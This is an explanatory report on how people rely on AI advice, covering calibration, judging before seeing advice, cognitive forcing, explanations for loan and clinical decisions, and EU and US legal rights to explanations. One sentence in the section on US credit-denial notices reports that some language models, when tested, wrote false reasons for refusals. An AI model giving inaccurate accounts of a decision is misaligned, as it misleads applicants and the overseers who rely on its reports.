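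*All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, shows the lowest rates at about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, but guesses more often than those two models.

These rates divide a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. They are easy to misread as the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and leaves 10 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but only 10 of its 90 answers, or 11%, are wrong. Another model answers 50 correctly and two wrongly, and leaves 48 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 4%, and about 4% of its answers are wrong. Someone who can look up the missing answers might prefer the second model.

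Developers' own figures also need careful reading. Fortune (2026) reported that, hours after announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's hallucination rate in the announcement from 4.2% to 2% and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates.

### When the confidence itself is wrong

Recalibration relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Suppose a hospital recalibrates its sepsis scores on a ward where 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, then uses them on a healthier ward where 1% do. If the scores separate sick patients from healthy ones equally well on both wards, a patient on the second ward with a displayed risk of 20% has a real risk of about 7%.

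Unusual patients pose a harder problem because the model may be very confident and wrong about them. For example, a rare disease may produce the same pulse, temperature and blood results as a common infection. The model's confidence depends on the information it receives, which may not include what makes the case unusual. A low calibration error on thousands of ordinary patients would do little to reveal this problem.

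Even on familiar cases, good average calibration can hide large errors. In the earlier bank example, the system was right about 40% of self-employed applicants and 90% of the others, or 80% overall. If the panel showed 80% confidence for everyone, the overall calibration error would be zero, but the system would be overconfident by 40 points about the self-employed and underconfident by 10 points about everyone else. The bank can find such errors only by checking calibration for each group, with enough known outcomes in each to tell a real gap from chance.

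## Changing when and how people see the advice

A bank can change how its staff use a model's advice without changing the model, its explanations or its confidence scores. It could require loan officers to record their own decision before seeing the advice, make them wait for it, let them adjust it, or show it for only some applications. These changes are usually easy to program, but some take up staff time. Several work by making people follow the advice less often, which helps only if the advice they reject is wrong.

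### Judging before seeing the advice

Anchoring is one reason to delay the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' assessments moved about halfway toward an AI's estimate on average, and time pressure increased this shift. People who answer first can compare the advice with their own answer, but they may also defend that answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by 42%, after adjusting for which answer was right.

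Xu and colleagues tested the order of advice in their experiments on skin diagnosis. They randomly assigned some participants to judge each photograph before seeing the AI's diagnosis, then revise their answer. The others saw the diagnosis first, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders for lay people and for primary care physicians, although the physicians' result does not rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

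Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. Their main evidence is the share of "deferential" participants, who got a photograph right only when the AI did too. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but not statistically significantly so. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. Only about 19 physicians saw each combination of order and display, so this increase amounts to three or four people.

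The order was random, so people who knew little dermatology should have been about equally common in both groups. That makes this comparison fairer than the one between deferential participants and everyone else, but it only tentatively supports the conclusion that seeing the AI first makes people defer to it more. Zewe's article on the study recommends asking users for a diagnosis first, then using the AI to suggest other conditions to consider.

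Other experiments have had mixed results on whether judging first protects people from wrong advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

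In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested judging recordings before seeing the AI's advice, using an AI that kept getting worse. They asked 48 people, mostly doctors but including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

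In the last ten, every recommendation was wrong. People who had judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. Because there were only two possible answers, the people who judged first followed wrong advice 48% of the time and the others 35%. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropouts, people who judged first also accepted more wrong advice.

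Schlicker's participants also became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgment instead of the AI's. Judging first makes every disagreement obvious, and people who believe the AI is nearly always right may take each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

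### Who gains from judging first

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can make people less likely to switch to that answer, whether it is right or wrong, as it did for the veterinary radiologists. When there are two possible answers, switching less often improves decisions only for people who are more accurate than the AI. A less accurate person is wrong in most of their disagreements with the AI, so their first answer is usually the mistake.

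Suppose a loan officer is right on 65% of applications and the bank's system on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 41 of every 100 applications. The system is right in 28 of these cases and the officer in 13. If judging each application before seeing the system's advice makes the officer 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the system's answer, the officer loses 2.8 correct decisions and gains 1.3. An officer who was right 90% of the time would lose 0.8 and gain 1.8.

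Forming a judgment before seeing the advice also takes time. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial in which clinicians saw an AI's opinion on each case either before or after forming their own. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI's opinion came first and 688 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds after the researchers removed six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. At 92 extra seconds per application, an officer who handles 30 a day would need another 46 minutes.

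The time may be worthwhile. In the same trial, clinicians who got the AI's opinion second scored 14.9% higher on decisions about what to do next than clinicians using only conventional resources. Judging alone may also help people keep the skills they would need if the AI failed. But *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that advice given after a diagnosis makes contradictions more obvious and can feel like a threat to senior experts, whose credibility depends on their own judgment.

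### Keeping the two judgments separate

Another procedure never shows anyone the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 decisions from earlier experiments on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

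The gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right. People who made their own judgment first and then saw the AI's correct advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person reached the correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people shown its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person avoided the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so the second person may repeat the AI's mistake without having seen it.

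The table applies these percentages to the officer who is right 65% of the time and the system that is right 80% of the time.

| Procedure | Correct decisions per 100 | Human judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer works alone | 65 | 100 |
| Officer judges, then sees the advice | 72 | 100 |
| Officer and system judge separately, second officer breaks ties | 78 | 141 |
| Bank follows every recommendation | 80 | 0 |

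The tie-breaking procedure is nearly as accurate as the system alone, and it ensures that at least one person supports every decision. But it takes 41% more human work in this example, and in Berger's datasets between 22% and 49% of cases went to a second person. The comparison is a little unfair, since the people who received advice had no colleague to help them. A better test would give both procedures the same number of staff hours.

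The tie-breaking procedure would also be a poor safeguard against a failing AI. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who received advice. It also depends on people being good at the task. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, the procedure did worse than advice with some kinds of explanation. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, because they would need to see only a minority of cases.

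### Making people stop and think

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Clinicians already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on people receiving AI advice, in an experiment with 199 participants.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others had one of three forcing designs:

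- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

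The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, people with these designs chose the right ingredient in about 67% of meals, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People with the forcing designs caught more of the AI's errors but seem to have rejected more of its correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

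The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Waiting 30 seconds may therefore work about as well as giving a first answer, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The researchers also reported that people disliked the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the difference in ratings was modest. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use it again were not significantly lower. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so user ratings would again be a poor basis for choosing a design.

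Forcing may also help people more if they score high on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers' answers that had both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient, so Buçinca and colleagues' finding of unequal benefits depends partly on how answers are scored.

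Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before their final verdict, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered "what if" questions about changing one of its steps, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

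People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, although users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but their results give little reason to prefer them to asking no questions.

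*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. They did particularly little for people with a low need for cognition. By contrast, *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection on the AI's explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

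*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked better. That fits Fok and Weld's argument, since people can check a complete path more easily than part of one.

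Forcing people to think about a decision probably works best when they could find the answer by thinking harder. People shown a meal can look again and notice the rice, and those without AI found the right ingredient about half the time. But a psychiatrist can't tell whether a patient will become violent just by spending another 30 seconds on the patient's file.

### Letting people adjust the advice

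Forcing is mainly meant to reduce overreliance, while giving users some control over the advice is meant to reduce the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more likely to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Their forecasts improved as a result, because they would otherwise have relied on their own, which were worse.

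Allowing limited adjustments can be useful even if people adjust badly. Suppose a bank lets the officer overrule 10 of the system's 100 recommendations, and the officer picks them at random. On average, the system would have been right about eight of those ten, so the officer gets 74 decisions right instead of the system's 80. That is still better than the 65 the officer would get right without the system. But if the officer would otherwise have followed every recommendation, allowing the changes results in six fewer correct decisions.

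In three experiments reported in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023), letting users adjust recommendations increased their trust, their sense of understanding the system, and their compliance. Explanations helped people follow the system's reasoning but made the task more complex, and could reduce trust and compliance among people who struggled with complex tasks. Higher compliance is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the users' own judgments.

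*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) compared control by the user with control by someone else. Its 181 participants rated three job applicants, saw a recommendation, and rated the applicants again. The study used the same measure as Logg and colleagues, the weight on advice, where 1 means adopting the advice fully.

| What participants were told | Average weight on advice |
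|---|---|
| The recommendation came from an AI | 0.06 |
| They could set the AI's priorities, such as work experience | 0.30 |
| A colleague had used the AI to produce the recommendation | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague had checked the AI's recommendations | 0.33 |

Only the last group moved significantly further than the first after correction for multiple comparisons. People who set the AI's priorities differed from the first group by almost as much, so the experiment doesn't show that checking by a colleague works better than direct control.

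The AI, the colleague and the check were fictional, and changing the priorities had no effect on the recommendations. People therefore gave more weight to advice that was no better than before. The experiment measured only how much people used the advice, and they would presumably have moved toward bad advice too. A bank that tells staff a colleague has checked the system should make sure the colleague had the time and information to find mistakes.

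Of these three studies, only Dietvorst's shows both better decisions and greater use of the system. The model in that study was more accurate than the participants. With a less accurate model, letting people make small adjustments could lead them to keep relying on advice they should reject.

### Training, feedback and local accuracy figures

A bank could teach its officers that the system often misjudges self-employed applicants, so that they ignore its advice only for those applicants. This training works only if staff can recognise from the screen which cases fit the error pattern. Telling them only that the system is wrong 20% of the time gives them reason to doubt every recommendation but doesn't help them choose which to reject.

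Evidence that training works is mostly indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy were less prone than the general public to accept an AI's advice uncritically. The researchers take this as a sign that education and training can reduce the problem. But the academy selects its students, who may have differed from the public before they arrived. A stronger test would randomly assign people from the same group to either see examples of the AI's typical errors or receive ordinary instructions.

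Habit and haste can also weaken the effect of training when people make decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which forcing doctors to stop and think improved accuracy more than teaching them about common errors in reasoning.

Li and Steyvers' participants learned how far to trust an AI when they were shown outcomes immediately. Marusich's participants also got this feedback, but they still followed more wrong advice when given explanations. A loan officer who has to wait months to see whether a borrower defaults would learn more from a prepared set of old cases with known outcomes, including some the system got wrong.

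Accuracy figures are easier to provide. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on predicting speed-date results, where both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed affected their trust. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people had relied too much on a poor adviser, and accuracy figures helped them too.

The figure has to describe how the system works now, with the people it is used on. Schlicker's participants had a figure of 96% from earlier testing, but the AI they were using fell from 90% to zero. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without being asked that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed.

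Individual users can't easily notice when a system becomes less accurate. If a bank's system falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, an officer who handles 50 applications a month will see about 12 or 13 errors instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Across 1,000 applications, the bank will see about 250 instead of 200, which is very unlikely to be chance. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring, because they can track results across many patients.

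For alerts, the most useful figure is the local positive predictive value, which varied widely between the health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. A ward could display a sentence such as "Last month, about one in seven of these alerts was followed by sepsis", along with the number of cases the system missed. Staff who saw only the first figure might forget that patients without an alert can also have sepsis.

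### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

The bank could hide the advice that officers should ignore instead of teaching them to recognize it. If the panel stayed blank for self-employed applicants, officers would not have to remember that the system is weak on those cases. The bank would still have to discover the weakness first and check regularly that it had not moved to another group.

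Hiding advice whenever the system is unsure is simpler but can remove useful advice. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, even the AI's least confident predictions were better than its users' own. The bank should hide advice where its officers do better than the system, which requires records of how well they do alone.

A button lets users choose whether to see the advice, as in Buçinca's second forcing design. This depends on people knowing when they need help, and a confident officer who is making a mistake may never click it.

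The software could also wait for the user's answer and then show the advice only if it differs. Xu and colleagues propose something similar for clinicians. The AI would give a brief reason in routine cases and more evidence, such as photographs of similar cases, when it disagrees with the first diagnosis. They also suggest asking for a second human opinion when the AI greatly changes someone's assessment. They did not test these ideas.

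Users would soon learn that a blank panel meant the system agreed with them, so it would still influence them. If the officer and the system made the same mistake, the blank panel could reassure the officer and end the review. The panel should therefore show whether it is blank because the system agrees or because the system performs poorly on this kind of applicant. Hiding advice can also remove advice that mattered. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting repeat sepsis alerts removed some of the better-timed ones.

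A bank could find out where its advice helps by hiding the panel for a random half of applications for a few months. It could then compare the officers' decisions with and without the panel for each type of applicant, and keep showing the panel for the types where it had improved decisions. The bank would have to wait to see which loans defaulted, and it would again have no results for rejected applicants. A radiology department could run the same test on old scans with confirmed diagnoses and have an answer within weeks.

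## Who asks for explanations and what the law requires

Most people say they want explanations from AI systems, but whether they look at one depends on whether the output surprised them and on what they might find out. If a bank puts the reasons for a recommendation behind a button, fewer loan officers will probably click it than say in a survey that they want explanations. Some of the people with the strongest claim to an explanation, such as rejected loan applicants, never use the system.

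### What clinicians say they want

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

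These answers are weaker evidence than the trust ratings in most experiments, because 35 of the 57 clinicians had never used AI in their clinical work and were guessing what would make them trust it. All 57 also volunteered for the survey, and the researchers couldn't calculate a response rate.

The researchers then interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts recommending a different intravenous fluid for some patients with infections. Seven preferred an alert with a full rationale and a link to the supporting study, and two wanted a short message with the link. The link led to evidence about the treatment, so these clinicians may have cared more about whether the new fluid works than about how the model had picked the patient. A hospital can provide that evidence even if the model cannot be explained.

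Ten of the 11 participants preferred alerts they could choose to open. Clinicians in the survey also rated "nondisruptive to workflow" highest among several conditions for adopting AI, at 4.47 out of 5. Showing a long explanation with every alert would give clinicians the transparency they want but also annoy them.

### Asking when the AI disagrees

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. They conclude that senior clinicians use an AI's output mainly to confirm their own view, and turn to the explanation when the output is unexpected or contains new information. Junior clinicians may want more detail because they are still learning to reason about patients.

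The interviews included an exercise with a prototype that predicted which patients would deteriorate. For each patient, two methods produced different explanations of the same correct alert. In one case, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the other method's factors did.

The clinicians mostly didn't mind poor explanations. Six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, then work out what was wrong with the patient. That makes sense if clinicians examine the patient after any alert. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would use a strange explanation to catch a false alert.

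Clinicians also want reasons they can act on. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of software that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. The staff used familiar test results to make sense of the display, but their judgments of risk depended heavily on patients' social circumstances. For example, if a patient keeps missing appointments for lack of transport, a case manager can't tell from a chart of past virus levels what help to arrange.

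Opening the explanation only after a disagreement saves time but leaves some errors unexamined. The loan officer who is right on 65% of applications and the system that is right on 80% would both be wrong on seven in every 100 if their errors were unrelated. An officer who looks at reasons only after disagreeing will never see the reasons for those seven, which are about a third of the system's 20 errors. The actual share of the system's errors that go unexamined is probably higher, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard.

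### When a dating site breaks its promise

Surprise also affects how people respond to explanations outside medicine. For *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a fake dating site and had 227 people use it. According to Penn State's account of the study, *To explain or not?*, single people answered questions about themselves and were told that the site normally finds five "Top Picks" for each user. The site then showed each of them two, five or ten.

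Participants got a detailed explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one, or none. According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations increased trust and the feeling of understanding when the site delivered either more or fewer picks than promised, while concise explanations worked better when it delivered five. In Penn State's slightly different account, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten picks, and people who got five needed none.

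The experiment had only about 25 people in each of its nine combinations of picks and explanations, too few to settle such fine differences. In both accounts, though, people who got fewer picks than promised benefited most from detail. Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that users who get fewer matches than expected may think something is wrong with them.

The researchers had fixed the number of picks in advance, and the explanations gave users no way to tell whether the matches were good. A company could use this finding to calm customers after a disappointing result without improving its product.

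### Avoiding an explanation that might reveal bias

People may also avoid an explanation because of what it could reveal. Chan tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private US lender (*Preference for Explainable AI*, US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2026).

Participants recruited online played loan officers and considered two unemployed borrowers. The AI rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow its recommendation to favour the low-risk borrower or override it by treating the two equally. They knew that the lender would act on the answers of one participant chosen at random. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants.

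Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the others received $1 only if the loan was repaid. Before deciding, most could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's risk prediction, and some could also choose whether to see the prediction itself. Some versions of the explanation used SHAP values to show that the high-risk borrower's race and gender had raised the predicted risk.

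Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the same paper, people whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points (19.5%) more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

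The difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to be purely financial, so they weren't simply trying to save time. Chan interprets their behavior as willful ignorance, in which people avoid information that would make a profitable choice harder to justify.

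When participants saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, they were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to override the AI and treat the borrowers equally. These figures imply that overrides rose from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three in four still didn't override it. Differences in how accurate participants thought the AI was did not explain the increase.

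Chan also let participants pay a little to cut someone else's bonus. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

The bonus explains only part of the avoidance, because many people with fixed pay also skipped the explanation. The participants were online workers with a dollar at stake. A loan officer has more money to gain from ignoring bias but could also lose their job over it, so the effect in a bank could be larger or smaller.

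### Undervaluing an explanation that would help

In a separate experiment, Chan removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants could buy an explanation showing whether the gap had led to the label. Chan used a pricing method that rewards people for honestly stating how much they value the explanation.

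Participants then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could use it to check whether the label was based on the gap. If it was, the AI had probably misread a harmless fact; otherwise, the warning still applied.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the explanation could add. Suppose the gap is the reason for half of such labels, and that borrowers who were studying repay 85% of the time when the gap was the reason and 40% of the time when it wasn't.

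| What the participant knows | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate only | Always "repaid" | 62.5% |
| The certificate and the explanation | "Repaid" if the gap was the reason, otherwise "defaulted" | 72.5% |

Someone who didn't know about the certificate might assume that the borrower had been fired and predict default whatever the explanation showed, so the explanation would not help them. It adds 10 percentage points for someone who does know.

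Chan's participants, by contrast, offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. They may have felt that they now knew enough. When Chan took participants through the reasoning step by step, their offers rose by 23.7%.

Hospital staff often know things about a patient that the AI does not. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is fast because the patient has just finished physiotherapy. If the pulse is the main reason for a sepsis alert, the nurse can discount the alert, but one based mainly on high lactate still needs attention. In many experiments, users have no extra information of this kind. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations can then make decisions worse when the AI is wrong. A hospital that offers explanations could therefore use a few worked cases to teach staff when their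 own knowledge should change how they interpret an explanation.

### Other purposes of an explanation

An explanation can be useful even if it never improves the user's decision. Suppose a bank declines a loan applicant and gives the 48-month repayment period as the main reason. Even if this doesn't help the loan officer, the applicant may know that the form should have listed 24 months, and can contest the decision or apply again.

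The kind of explanation borrowers want can depend on the lender's decision. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), people preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual when the lender had approved the loan, but had no clear preference when it had refused. Software can also explain the same credit model differently to each user. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) presents a toolkit that shows loan officers how similar past borrowers repaid.

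An explanation can also be evidence of discrimination. Chan's AI used race and gender as inputs, so the SHAP values could show their effect. US law forbids lenders from basing credit decisions on them. A model without those inputs can still disadvantage a group through something correlated with them, such as a postcode, and the explanation for each applicant would then list only the postcode. An investigator would have to compare many decisions across groups to find that pattern.

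*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) proposes that regulators let lenders use complex models, provided that a simple explanation of the model shows no conflict with the regulator's aims. Allowing only models that people can fully understand would make predictions less accurate. The explanation should focus on the suspected problem. For example, a regulator worried about losses in a recession should ask about the inputs most likely to identify risk in a recession, even if other inputs matter more in normal years.

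This purpose can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a participant in Chan's experiment overrides the AI because it penalised a borrower for her race, and the borrower later defaults. Measured by accuracy alone, the override was underreliance. But the explanation served this purpose because it let the participant refuse to take part in discrimination.

Explanations also help to establish who is responsible for a decision. If a patient dies after a nurse dismisses an alert, investigators will need to know what the screen showed, including any reasons for the alert. A hospital can keep that record even if nobody opened the explanation. Some questions about responsibility concern the company rather than a single output. *Dating Apps and the Right to an Explanation* (2026), a philosophy article, argues that users should have a legal right to know whether an app is designed to prolong their search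 for a partner needlessly, and that they should be able to learn which honest changes to their profiles would help.

An explanation has to be faithful to serve any of these purposes. An applicant who corrects a factor that played no part in the refusal wastes the effort, and a false list of reasons could hide discrimination.

### Explanations for declined applicants

The law gives different explanations to different people, and some of the rules don't apply yet.

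| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit-denial notices | The applicant | The main reasons for the refusal | In force |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The person affected by an automated decision | How the system used that person's data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since August 2026, with large gaps |
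| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation using the system and its staff | How to interpret, oversee and override the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | The clinician | The basis for a recommendation | Revised in January 2026, not binding |

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, and the regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

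The notice can still be very short. It may list "length of employment" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant. Lenders that use language models to write these notices could also give applicants false reasons, as some models did in Van den Bulck and colleagues' tests.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found their credit too poor.

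The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement. The company might meet it by explaining how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

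The court tied this right to the person's ability to contest the decision. The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, but in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank may therefore still be subject to the rule if a loan officer has the final word but approves whatever the panel recommends.

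### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI's help. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't explicitly require an account of how the model calculated its output.

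This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment. Article 86 falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026, which appears in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable. But the right's practical effect today is doubtful, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

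The same regulation largely exempts older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to its makers and users only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of an unchanged product are also exempt. As written, this seems to mean that a bank could keep using a 2025 credit model for years without owing anyone an Article 86 explanation. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

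Articles 13 and 14 are about the people who use the system. Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks. It doesn't require a reason for every recommendation, so a developer may be able to comply largely with good documentation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. A developer can meet this duty with an override button and a warning, but these don't ensure that staff will override the right recommendations.

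Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, a group in which National Law Review includes medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, though Article 86 doesn't cover this group. A European patient will therefore generally have no right under the Act to an explanation of a sepsis alert, unless the software also has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

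### Decision support for clinicians in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some decision-support software as a medical device and may require the developer to show that it is safe and effective. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

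The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers meet that condition by telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how its method works and how well it performed in testing. The revision is more lenient than the 2022 version toward software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

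The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the reasons will think for themselves. The experiments only partly support this, since step-by-step reasoning didn't help the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study reject more wrong diagnoses.

The FDA is more cautious about urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis therefore generally counts as a medical device, no matter how well its developer explains it.
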